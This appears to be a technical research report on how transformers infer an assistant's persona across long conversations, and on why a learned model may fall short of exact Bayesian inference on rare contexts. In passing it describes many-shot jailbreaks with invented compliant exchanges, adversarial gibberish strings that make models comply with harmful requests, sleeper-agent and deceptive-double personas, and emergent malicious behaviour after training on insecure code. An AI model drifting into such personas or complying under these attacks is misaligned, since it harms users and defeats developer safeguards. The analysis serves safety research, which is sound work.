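# The amortization gap in transformer inference on long, unusual conversations

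## Language models, personas and learned inference

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Good predictions depend on who is writing, because a contract lawyer and an angry teenager will finish the same sentence differently. The network isn't programmed to guess at the writer, but learns to do so during training because it improves prediction, and the way it guesses is fitted to the training data. The *amortization gap* is one way these guesses can fall short. A single network has to handle an enormous number of inference problems, and it may handle the common ones well and some rare ones badly. A long conversation written mostly by the model itself could be one of the rare problems it handles badly. If so, that would weaken the argument that an AI assistant with a long record of good behaviour in a conversation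 will continue to behave well because of that record.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Text enters the network as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first phase of training, the network receives the opening of a document and outputs a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities form its *predictive distribution*. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token, and an optimizer adjusts the network's *weights* (its internal numerical settings) to reduce the average loss. The weights stay fixed after training, so any change in the network's behavior between the first and the five-hundredth message of a conversation comes from a change in the *context*, the text that precedes the predicted token.

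A *base model* is a network that has only been pretrained, and it continues documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a long post from the AI developer Anthropic, describes how even a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant if its input is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and it writes the Assistant's turn. An early version of this method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. Developers now also change the weights again in *post-training*, where they give the network such dialogues and reinforce the replies they prefer. The post-trained assistant still produces one token at a time, and each token joins the context for the next. After enough exchanges with a terse user, most of the context is text that the model itself wrote.

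### Why prediction rewards guessing the source

Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Continuing the story well requires keeping track of what each of them wants and knows. The same is true of continuing a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a network learns to imitate *personas*. In this report, a persona is a kind of speaker whose way of writing the network can predict.

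The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose that every document comes from some source $\tau$ that the reader cannot see. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes the best possible prediction of the next token $x_t$ from the context $x_{<t}$ as

$$Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\tau} Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tau)\; Q(\tau \mid x_{<t}).$$

The first factor is the probability distribution over what a given source would write next. The second is the *posterior*, the probability of that source given the context. An exact reasoner averages the sources' distributions, weighted by the posterior. A network that didn't use the context to update the probability of each source would have higher loss on every document whose opening reveals its author.

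Researchers first encountered this idea as an explanation of *in-context learning*, in which text in the input changes a model's predictions while its weights stay fixed. The standard example is a prompt with a few solved problems and one unsolved problem. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for a much broader definition that covers any use of earlier context to lower the loss on later text. This includes role play. In one case they cite, a model produced better translations from a prompt introducing a masterful French translator than from a simple prompt with worked examples.

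*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard hidden-variable account. If a model is given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" and answers "Polish", then on this account it has inferred a hidden concept that the examples share, here the pattern of encyclopedia biographies that move from name to nationality. In the theory, each training document starts with a random draw of a concept $\tau$. The concept fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates the document by moving between unobserved states and emitting a token from each. A prompt concatenates $n$ examples produced under one concept $\tau^*$.

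How sure does an exact reasoner become of $\tau^*$? Leaving aside prior probabilities, Xie and colleagues show that the weight of a rival concept relative to the true one is

$$\exp\big(n\, r_n(\tau)\big), \qquad r_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \tau)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \tau^*)}.$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative number for every rival, the rivals' weights shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, and the most probable answer becomes the right one. This requires the true concept to be among those in the training distribution and to be distinguishable, meaning that each example must provide more information about the concept than the awkward joins between examples destroy. The joins are awkward because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt as a whole is improbable under the training distribution. Xie and colleagues also assume that the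 language model fits the training distribution exactly, which they state in a single sentence and then set aside.

In the formula, $\tau$ can be something other than a task or a biography. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* applies the same reasoning to conversation. When a model generates an assistant's replies, the assistant's persona is the model's inference about the process behind the text, and the replies tend to stay consistent with the behaviour already in the context.

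### The persona selection model

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* turns this picture into a general theory of AI assistants. In its formal statement, pretraining gives the network a distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then works like evidence, because training on a reply $y$ to an input $x$ raises the weight of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have said $y$ and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, and the text of a conversation "further conditions this posterior". One can then predict what the product will do by asking what the Assistant character would do.

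The persona theory explains some odd findings. Researchers who trained a model to insert security vulnerabilities into code found that it also began to express a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. According to the theory, sabotage is evidence of a malicious character unless it was requested, in which case it is evidence of an obedient one. *Story Imprinting* (2026) later fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, with no Assistant in them, and found that the characters' traits could still carry over to the Assistant. Findings like these suggest that the network uses some of the same mechanisms to represent the Assistant and other characters. However, they concern how training changes the weights, which stay fixed during a long conversation.

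Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete the theory is. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the simulated character. At the other, known as the "masked shoggoth" view, the network has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might build a simple "router" that switches personas to pursue a goal that no single persona has. They think the strictest reading, on which a post-trained model is still purely a text predictor with updated beliefs, is somewhat too strong. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a text in which a user is about to flip a coin, with heads leading to a harmless dice problem and tails to a script for poisoning a city's water supply. A pure predictor would have no reason to favour either side, but the model wrote "heads"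 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model typically stayed near even odds across fifty variants of the text.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, says that future models may become less persona-like as post-training gets longer and heavier. An outside essay, *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, argues that persona theory is already an incomplete account of how AI behaves and will remain one.

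The post also cautions that the network may not simulate the Assistant *well*, a caveat that bears more directly on long conversations. Marks and colleagues discuss strings of near-gibberish, found by automated search, that make models comply with harmful requests. They guess that such a string exploits a bug and makes the simulation of the same Assistant go wrong. They doubt that the network treats the string as a sign of a compliant Assistant. The theory therefore allows for inputs on which the network's behaviour departs from what the evidence in the text warrants.

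### Amortized inference

Suppose a café owner has thirty days of records of the temperature and the number of cold drinks sold, and wants a forecast for a day at 27 degrees. Many curves could relate sales to temperature. A Bayesian forecaster gives every curve a prior probability, reweights the curves by how well they fit the thirty days to get a posterior, and uses those weights to average the curves' predictions. Except in special cases, the posterior and the average can't be computed exactly, and the usual approximations run a slow sampling or optimization procedure that has to start again for each new café.

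*Amortized inference* pays most of the cost in advance. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in the following way:

1. Draw a random curve from the prior.
2. Generate a small dataset $D$ from it, plus a further point with input $x$ and value $y$.
3. Show the network $D$ and $x$, hide $y$, and have it output probabilities for the hidden value.
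4. Adjust the weights to lower $-\log q(y \mid x, D)$, where $q$ is the network's answer, and repeat with a fresh curve.

After enough rounds, the network can take a real dataset it has never seen and return a forecast in a single pass, with no further training. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the gain as moving computation from the moment of use to a single training phase that serves any number of later problems. On one family of regression problems, Müller and colleagues found that their network ran more than 200 times as fast as a common approximation and 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast as a leading sampling method, and its forecasts were also closer to the exact ones. In a simpler family, where they could compute the exact answer, the network's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from it.

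Their network goes straight from data to forecast, "without ever instantiating the posterior", so it never lists the curves or their probabilities. The training target makes this possible. They prove that, averaged over datasets drawn from the prior, the loss equals the divergence between the network's forecast and the exact Bayesian one, up to a constant. Lowering the loss therefore pulls the forecasts toward the exact ones, whether or not anything inside the network resembles a posterior.

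A pretrained language model fits the same description, with the document so far in place of the dataset, the unseen source in place of the curve, and the next token in place of the hidden value. The loss is the same negative logarithm. The network outputs only token probabilities, but these can match the predictions of a reasoner who keeps an explicit distribution over personas. *R$^2$A* (2026) makes a similar point about the persona selection model. It splits a model's behaviour into a distribution over persona states and the behaviour that each state produces, and notes that this split describes a function and does not require two separate modules. The phrase "posterior over personas" therefore describes a language model's predictions in terms of the mixture of speakers that would have made them.

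Müller and colleagues wrote the simulator, so they knew the prior, and for simple priors they could compare the network's predictions with the exact answer. But nobody can write down the prior over sources behind a web-scale collection of text, so when a language model makes an odd prediction in a strange conversation, there is no exact answer to compare it with.

### The persona-convergence argument

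With these pieces in place, the hopeful argument about long conversations runs as follows.

1. The Assistant's next reply depends on the conversation through a posterior over personas.
2. Each well-behaved reply is more probable under a well-behaved persona than under its rivals, so each one is evidence for that persona.
3. An exact reasoner adds this evidence up, and after a long run of good conduct is almost certain of the well-behaved persona.
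4. On such a conversation, the network's predictions match the exact reasoner's.

Some attacks on assistants fill the prompt with dozens of invented exchanges in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests. According to Marks and colleagues, these attacks succeed because the examples are overwhelming evidence for an Assistant that complies with everything. By the same reasoning, the longer a conversation has gone well, the more firmly the model should stay in character.

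Premise 1 stands or falls with the persona selection model and inherits the doubts about it.

Premise 2 is weak because a persona that later behaves badly can write the same polite replies as a reliably good one. Marks and colleagues mention that a network might simulate a whole story around the Assistant, in which it is sincerely helpful until it becomes corrupted, or is a sleeper agent without knowing it. The polite replies are about equally probable under such a character and a reliably good one, so even a thousand of them barely help to tell the two apart. This is Xie and colleagues' distinguishability condition in another setting. At best, the argument shows convergence on the set of personas that would have behaved well *so far*.

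If premise 2 holds, premise 3 follows by arithmetic. If every reply is twice as probable under the good persona as under a given rival, ten replies multiply the odds in favor of the good persona by about a thousand. Real models show a similar pattern. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model's apparent belief rises along an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, as a probability does when its odds grow by a steady factor. However, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-training seems to tie models only loosely to the Assistant persona, and that some conversations pull them away from it.

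Premise 4 applies an assumption that Xie and colleagues made for their proof to long, self-written dialogues, and their own experiments are a reason not to accept it without evidence. They trained several networks on the same artificial text, built from five concepts, and tested them on prompts of 64 concatenated examples. With a 50-token vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network) had almost the same loss on held-out training-style text, 1.33 and 1.35, but the transformer was right on 85% of the prompts and the LSTM on 96%. Exact inference under a single training distribution gives a single answer to each prompt, so the two networks cannot both have been computing it, despite their similar losses. With a 150-token vocabulary, the same transformer came within about a percentage point of the LSTM. These were small networks trained on toy data, and the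 prompts were nothing like dialogue. But the prompts were improbable under the training distribution, and on improbable text a network's answer can differ from the exact one by an amount called the *inference gap*, of which the amortization gap is a component.

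## Exact inference in a long conversation and the definition of the gap

To measure how far a network falls short of exact inference, we have to know what exact inference would do in a long conversation. We can work this out by hand for two personas that differ in a single habit.

### Two personas and a running total

Suppose every assistant in the training text is one of two personas. Persona A is patient and accounts for 90% of the conversations. Persona B is curt and accounts for the other 10%. They write alike except that A ends 61.1% of its replies with an offer of further help, and B ends 38.9% that way. A reader follows a new conversation and wants to know which persona is writing.

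With a finite list of possible sources, Bayes' rule needs only enumeration, as Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, explain. One multiplies each source's prior by the probability that source gives to the text, then divides by the sum over all sources. For two personas it is easier to take the ratio, because the sum cancels, and a logarithm turns the remaining product into a running total:

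$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid x_{1:t})}{P(B\mid x_{1:t})} \;=\; \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln\frac{p_A(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{p_B(x_i\mid x_{<i})}.$$

Here $x_i$ is a whole turn of the conversation. The left side is the *log-odds* for A, measured in *nats* (units of natural logarithm). It starts at $\ln 9 = 2.197$. A reply that ends with an offer adds $\ln(0.611/0.389) = 0.45$, and a reply without one subtracts 0.45.

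If A is writing, the total goes up more often than down, and the average gain is 0.1 nats per turn. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two personas' ways of writing,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. If B is writing, the total falls by 0.1 per turn on average. The table converts these average log-odds back into probabilities.

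| Turns | Log-odds if A writes | Probability of B | Log-odds if B writes | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.197 | 0.10 | 2.197 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 3.197 | 0.039 | 1.197 | 0.77 |
| 22 | 4.397 | 0.012 | −0.003 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 7.197 | 0.00075 | −2.803 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 12.197 | 0.000005 | −7.803 | 0.0004 |

When B is the source, the average log-odds cross zero at about turn 22. Until then, an exact reasoner typically favours A, which is wrong but justified by the prior. Individual conversations vary widely, and in roughly one in five the reasoner still favours A after 50 turns. A stronger prior of 99% for A only delays the average crossing to about turn 46.

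The sum doesn't require the turns to be independent, because each term conditions on everything before it. This matters because writers repeat themselves in dialogue. If both personas tend to keep whatever closing line they used first, the tenth offer of help is almost as probable under B as under A and adds almost nothing to the sum. The user's messages also contribute to the sum unless both personas receive the same kinds of message. The 0.1 nats per turn in the example is an assumption, and real personas could be much easier or harder to separate.

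### Conditions for settling on the right persona

The correct persona ends up with the higher posterior probability in both halves of the table because the example meets Xie and colleagues' two conditions: the true source is among the hypotheses and can be told apart from its rival. Joseph Doob proved a general version of this result in 1949. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states it for a source drawn from the prior and observations drawn independently from that source. If no two sources have the same distribution of observations, the posterior concentrates on the true source with probability 1.

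A reasoner whose prior omits the true source can't identify that source, however much data it sees. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the extreme case of an agent who is certain from the start that a quantity is zero and stays certain regardless of the data.

Another, less obvious limit of Doob's theorem is that it guarantees convergence only for a set of sources with prior probability 1 (*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, 2018). *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) describes it as a major drawback that the theorem doesn't identify which sources belong to that set. This doesn't matter for a finite list of personas with positive priors, because the set must include all of them. But if personas vary continuously, say in their degree of warmth, then any exact degree has prior probability zero, and the theorem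 alone doesn't guarantee convergence for it.

Telling the personas apart also requires more in a dialogue than in a series of identical draws. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) extends the question to independent observations whose distributions change over the series. The result then depends on whether the sources are *orthogonal*. Two personas are orthogonal if some set of endless conversations has probability one under A and zero under B. Having different habits isn't enough. Suppose each turn carries half as much evidence as the one before, because the style already on the page increasingly determines what any writer would add. If the first turn carries 0.1 nats, the expected total never exceeds 0.2. Even if B is the source, an exact reasoner's average log-odds for A then level off at about 2.0, or 88%, however long the conversation runs.

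Even where convergence occurs, the theorem doesn't give a bound on how long it takes. If the rival is a sleeper agent that writes exactly like A at first, the log-odds don't change until the agent turns hostile.

### When the reasoner writes the text itself

So far the reasoner has only been reading. Now let it generate the replies by *plain sampling*, so that each reply comes up with exactly the probability that the predictive distribution gives it. Write $\pi$ for the current probability of A. The next reply $x$ has probability

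$$q(x)=\pi\,p_A(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_B(x),$$

and once $x$ is on the page, the probability of A becomes $\pi\,p_A(x)/q(x)$. Averaged over all the replies that might have come up, this is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{\pi\,p_A(x)}{q(x)}=\pi\sum_x p_A(x)=\pi .$$

In the example, the first reply has a 0.589 probability of ending with an offer of help, which would raise A to 0.934, and a 0.411 probability of ending without one, which would lower A to 0.851. The weighted average is 0.9, the starting value. The same holds at every later turn, so the average belief stays at 0.9 throughout the conversation. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*.

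Individual runs don't stay at 0.9. A martingale confined between 0 and 1 has to settle down, a fact that *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) uses to show that a Bayesian's average estimate converges. If the personas are orthogonal, the belief can only settle at 0 or at 1. An average of 0.9 then requires that 90% of runs settle on A and 10% on B. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, note an equivalence that gives the same answer faster: sampling from the predictive distribution amounts to drawing the hidden variable first and then acting on it. The self-written conversation as a whole has probability

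$$0.9\,p_A(x_{1:T})+0.1\,p_B(x_{1:T}),$$

just as if someone had picked a persona before the first word and kept to it.

This limits the persona-convergence argument even when inference is perfect. A long record of good replies makes it likely that the present run is one of the 90%, but it doesn't reduce the share of runs that go to B, because the prior fixed that share at the start.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain the intuition with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and has a language model make up the other 50. On average the invented patients shouldn't change the prediction for a real one, since they contain no new information. Their version of the martingale property concerns predictions:

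$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n}).$$

It applies to *exchangeable* data, where order carries no information, and they report that large language models violate it in some settings. Conversations aren't exchangeable, because a reply to a greeting should differ from a reply to a goodbye. An exact reasoner's predictions can therefore change over a dialogue without any error in its reasoning, but its average belief about the persona still has to stay constant under plain sampling.

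The 90/10 split depends on both exact inference and plain sampling. If the reasoner instead always writes its most probable reply, it ends the first reply with an offer of help, because an offer has probability 0.589. Each offer raises the probability of persona A, which makes another offer more probable, so every run ends at A.

### The collapse argument

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an online essay, offers an opposing conjecture. It pairs a well-behaved character with a deceptive double who pretends to be that character. One rebellious line would permanently rule out the good character, but no line could rule out the double, who can imitate anything the good character writes. The essay concludes that in a sufficiently long conversation, the model will end up playing the double.

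This doesn't follow for an exact reasoner. If the double has a prior of 10% and slips in 5% of its replies, while the good character never slips, each clean reply is slightly more probable under the good character. After 50 clean replies, the probability of the double has fallen from 10% to 0.85%, and the chance of a slip in the next reply has fallen from 0.5% to 0.04%. Measured from the start, the chance of ever seeing a slip in an endless conversation is 10%, the double's prior. If the double instead never slips before turn 200, clean replies up to that point don't change its probability, but the chance of an eventual slip is still no more than 10%.

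The conclusion is much closer to the truth for a reasoner with a short memory. If it sees only the last ten replies and starts from the prior each time, the probability of the double never falls below about 6.2%, and each new reply has a 0.31% chance of a slip. Over 1,000 replies, the chance of at least one slip is about 96%. This reasoner discards evidence that an exact one would keep, but the resulting error in any one reply is tiny.

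### Why real users break the condition

The martingale result assumes that all new text comes from the reasoner's own predictions, but in a real conversation half of the turns come from someone else.

Suppose that in the training conversations users complain in 38.9% of their messages to A, who is patient, and in 61.1% of their messages to B, who is curt. A reasoner that starts with a belief of 0.9 in A expects the first message to be a complaint with probability 0.411, and if complaints arrive at that rate, its average belief stays at 0.9. But a particular user may complain in every message because the trains are late. Each complaint lowers the log-odds of A by 0.45 nats, and after five of them the probability of A is just under one half. The reasoner has applied Bayes' rule correctly to each message, but its belief drifts because the messages come from a different distribution than the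 one the reasoner predicted.

Facts outside the conversation cause a different problem. Ortega and colleagues illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the chosen box, even though that box holds the frog half the time.

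Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They fix it by treating the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no evidence about their causes. Choosing a box doesn't change where the prize is. But if a persona exists only in the text, a sampled reply helps determine which persona the text contains. An assistant's replies usually involve both sorts of hidden variable. When an assistant writes that a user's program fails on line 12, the confident tone is evidence about the persona, but the claim is not evidence about line 12. The user's next message will depend on the actual program, in which line 12 may be fine.

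### The decomposition of Cremer, Li and Duvenaud

A trained network only approximates the exact inference described above. The standard terms for this shortfall come from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018). A variational autoencoder is a network that models each image $x$ as generated from a hidden code $z$, a short list of numbers. Its encoder reads an image and outputs an approximate posterior $q(z\mid x)$ over codes, usually a bell curve with a separate mean and width for each number. The exact posterior $p(z\mid x)$ can have a shape that no such bell curve matches.

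Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the family of distributions that the encoder is allowed to output, and let $q^*$ be the member of that family closest to the exact posterior for the image in question. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{inference gap}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{amortization gap}},\qquad q^*=\arg\min_{q'\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathrm{KL}(q'\,\|\,p).$$

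The approximation gap is the error that remains because even the best bell curve in the family, $q^*$, has the wrong shape. The amortization gap is the further error from the encoder outputting a worse bell curve than $q^*$. This gap can't be negative, because $q^*$ is by definition at least as close to the true posterior as any other member of the family. To find $q^*$, Cremer and colleagues fitted a separate bell curve to each image by direct optimization, without the encoder. On small pictures of clothing, one of their models had an inference gap of 7.28 nats, made up of an approximation gap of 3.06 and an amortization gap of 4.22.

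*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) restates the two gaps for models of sequences, a setting closer to dialogue. It also lists inference networks that condition on only part of the sequence, a restriction similar to the ten-reply memory above.

### Defining the gap for a transformer

The decomposition compares posteriors, but a language model outputs only token probabilities. There is also no unique exact posterior to compare it with, because the same text probabilities can be divided into personas in many ways.

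In the example, we could replace A and B with a single persona M that ends its first reply with an offer of help 58.9% of the time. M then becomes more likely to repeat what it has done before, by exactly the amounts that Bayes' rule gave for the mixture. M assigns every possible conversation the same probability as the mixture of A and B, so these probabilities can't determine whether a reader is gradually learning which persona is writing or there was only ever one. Falck and colleagues explain that, for exchangeable data, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti gives the sequence a standard form, a mixture of sources that each produce independent observations. Dialogue isn't exchangeable, so it has no such form by default.

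The predictions are the same under both descriptions, so the gap should be a distance between predictions. Let $p^*$ be the process that produced the training text, let $c$ be a context, and let $q_\theta$ be the network with weights $\theta$. The inference gap on $c$ is

$$G(c)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\big)=\sum_y p^*(y\mid c)\,\ln\frac{p^*(y\mid c)}{q_\theta(y\mid c)},$$

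where $y$ ranges over possible next tokens. The exact prediction $p^*(y\mid c)$ is the probability of the context followed by $y$, divided by the probability of the context, so it exists wherever the context has positive probability, however small. For a context with probability zero the division has no meaning, and there is no correct answer for the network to miss. Here $p^*$ has to be the process behind the collected documents. Under the finite collection itself, nearly every new conversation would have probability zero.

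To split the gap, let $\mathcal{Q}$ now contain the next-token distributions that the architecture can express, and let $q^*_c$ be the member with the smallest divergence from $p^*(\cdot\mid c)$. Then

$$A(c)=G(c)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q^*_c\big)$$

is the amortization gap on $c$. Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, does something similar for networks that learn to forecast curves from data points. He bounds the divergence between exact and learned predictions and, following Cremer and colleagues, defines the amortization gap between posteriors for a single fixed context.

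His analysis also shows that the split between amortization gap and approximation gap depends on a convention. One type of network he studies averages its data points into a summary, which loses information that the exact answer needs and that training can't recover. Young counts the resulting error as amortization gap because the family of outputs contains the right answer for any single dataset. Someone who defined the family as everything the averaging architecture can compute across all datasets would count it as approximation gap. The same ambiguity affects a transformer that can't access the start of a long conversation. The total $G(c)$ is the same under either convention.

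$G(c)$ also reverses the order of the two distributions in Cremer and colleagues' divergence, putting the exact distribution first and the approximation second. This order matches the loss that language models minimize. Mittal, Bengio and colleagues (2025) explain in *In-Context Parametric Inference* that minimizing with the approximation first tends to produce answers that cover only some of the possibilities, while minimizing with the exact distribution first produces answers that are too spread out.

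As a result, $G(c)$ is large when the network assigns almost no probability to something the exact reasoner considers likely, and small when it assigns a little extra probability to something the exact reasoner considers almost impossible. The reasoner with a ten-reply memory makes the second kind of error. After 50 clean replies, its chance of a slip is 0.31%, compared with the exact 0.04%, and the gap for that reply is about 0.002 nats. Despite this small gap, nearly every run of 1,000 replies with the ten-reply memory contained a slip, compared with at most one run in ten for the exact reasoner.

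The gap in predictions can also be small when the error about the persona is large. For example, a network might never update and keep predicting offers of help at the opening rate of 58.9%. If A is the writer, the gap after 50 turns is about 0.001 nats per reply, because A's true rate is only slightly higher. The same failure to update is easy to see only if B is the writer, when the gap after 100 turns is about 0.08 nats per reply.

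For a reply of several tokens, the gaps add up:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y_{1:m}\mid c)\,\|\,q_\theta(y_{1:m}\mid c)\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<i}\sim p^*}\big[G(c,y_{<i})\big].$$

The expectation is taken over partial replies sampled from the exact process. When a network generates text, it continues its own partial replies instead, and its gap may be larger on those.

### What the gap leaves out

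An assistant can go wrong in a long conversation without any inference gap. One cause is *misspecification*, which Mittal and colleagues define as the true model not being in the class under consideration. Suppose a third persona, C, ends 52% of its replies with an offer of help and invents its sources, which A and B never do. A reasoner that knows only A and B and looks only at the closing lines will find C slightly more like A. Its log-odds for A rise by an average of 0.018 nats per turn, and after 200 turns it is 99.7% sure of A. A network that reproduces this answer exactly has a gap of zero. Its error comes from leaving C out of the hypotheses, so better inference over A and B wouldn't help.

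Correct updating can look like a failure too. The user who complained about late trains lowered the probability of A from 90% to below 50% in five messages, so a network that became curt in response would be consistent with exact inference under its training distribution. The same may be true of a network that responds to attacks that fill a prompt with invented examples of compliance. A developer may still want the assistant to keep its original persona, but a change of persona shows an inference gap only if the change was larger or smaller than the text warranted, and judging that requires an estimate of $p^*(\cdot\mid c)$.

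Post-training adds another difficulty because it changes the target. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models make more concentrated predictions on text they wrote themselves than on text by other models, including when all the models were instructed to play a pirate or a scientist. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions were most concentrated when it both wrote and read the text as the default Assistant, and more spread out when the writing and reading personas differed. If one measured such a model against the process behind its pretraining text, some of this extra concentration could look like an inference gap, even if post-training caused it.

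If post-training consists of imitating sample dialogues, one can replace $p^*$ with the process that generated those dialogues. Reinforcement learning on preferred replies is harder to fit into the definition, because it provides scores for replies rather than text whose conditional probabilities the network should match. The definition therefore works best for base models, but most people who have long conversations with an assistant are talking to a post-trained model.

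## What low training loss guarantees on rare conversations

The gap $G(c)$ measures a network's error on a single context, but training lowers an average over a huge number of contexts. On each context the expected loss has two parts, which Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, separates in the standard way:

$$\text{expected loss on } c \;=\; H\big(p^*(\cdot\mid c)\big)\;+\;G(c).$$

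The first part is the *entropy* of the exact prediction. Even an exact reasoner has this loss, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next, and no change to the weights can reduce it. Training can therefore lower only the second part. Call each place in the training text where the network has to predict a token a *position*, and let $w(c)$ be the share of positions that have $c$ as their context. The quantity that training pushes down is

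$$d=\sum_c w(c)\,G(c).$$

Fan argues that a network with enough capacity and data that minimizes the loss can come arbitrarily close to the exact reasoner "in expected log-loss", which is an average over training contexts. A real network stops at some positive gap $d$. Nobody knows the value of $d$ for web text, because developers observe only the sum of the two parts of the loss.

### From the average to a rare class

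Take any class of contexts, such as all those that come late in a long assistant conversation. Let $e$ be its share of the training positions and $G_S$ the average gap within it. Gaps are never negative, so accurate predictions elsewhere can't cancel errors inside the class. It follows that $d\ge e\,G_S$, or

$$G_S\le \frac{d}{e}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.01 nats. A class with 10% of the positions can have an average gap of at most 0.1 nats, so the network gives the actual next tokens at least about 90% of the probability an exact reasoner would give them (as a geometric mean). For a class with 1% of the positions, the limit is 1 nat, or about 37% of the exact probability. For a class with 0.1%, it is 10 nats, which hardly limits the gap.

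If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a network that ignores the context and gives each token the same probability has a gap of at most $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$ nats. With $d = 0.01$ nats, the bound $d/e$ reaches 11.5 nats when $e$ is about 0.00087. For any class rarer than that, a network could guess uniformly on every context in the class, predict perfectly everywhere else, and still have an average gap within 0.01 nats. The bound exceeds 11.5 nats for these classes because a network that confidently predicts the wrong token does worse than one that guesses uniformly.

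This bound is a worst case and doesn't predict that any network will fail. To reach it, a network would have to be exact on more than 99.9% of positions and useless on the rest. If the error were spread evenly, long conversations would have a gap of 0.01 nats, the same as other text. The bound also doesn't account for similarities between early and late turns. The two-hundredth turn of a dialogue looks a lot like the twentieth, so a network that handles one well is probably not useless on the other.

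However, a failure to infer the persona can add far less loss than blind guessing. Persona A usually ends a reply with an offer of help, and persona B usually doesn't. A network might update correctly for 100 turns and then go back to predicting offers at the opening rate of 58.9%. Under the 90/10 prior, its gap on those later replies would average about 0.009 nats. If one reply in a thousand comes that late, the failure adds 0.000009 nats per reply to the average gap. An average gap of 0.01 nats could include about a thousand failures of this size, and nobody would notice a single one by watching the training loss.

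The share $e$ is measured over positions, so one 500-message conversation weighs as much as many short ones. Finding $e$ for long assistant conversations requires counting positions in the training text.

### A bounded density ratio

To get a guarantee for a new set of contexts, one needs some link between them and the training contexts. The simplest link is a limit on how much more common any context can be in use than in training. Let $w_{\text{test}}(c)$ be the share of $c$ in use, and suppose that for every context

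$$w_{\text{test}}(c)\le\kappa\,w(c).$$

Then the average gap in use is

$$\sum_c w_{\text{test}}(c)\,G(c)\;\le\;\kappa\sum_c w(c)\,G(c)\;=\;\kappa d.$$

The bound $d/e$ is the special case $\kappa=1/e$. It applies when the deployed network receives only contexts from a class with share $e$, in the same relative proportions as in training, so each one is $1/e$ times as common as it was in training.

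Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, use this condition in a theorem about prompts made of worked examples. They start with the average distance between a pretrained transformer's predictions and the exact ones. One part of it shrinks exponentially as the network gets deeper, under smoothness conditions, and another shrinks as the training data grows. All of this concerns contexts from the pretraining distribution. To extend it to prompts from elsewhere, they assume a bounded density ratio $\kappa$. They then compare the network with a reasoner who knows the true concept from the start, and bound the network's extra loss per example, up to constants, by

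$$\frac{\beta}{T}+\kappa\, b^*\,\Delta_{\text{pre}}.$$

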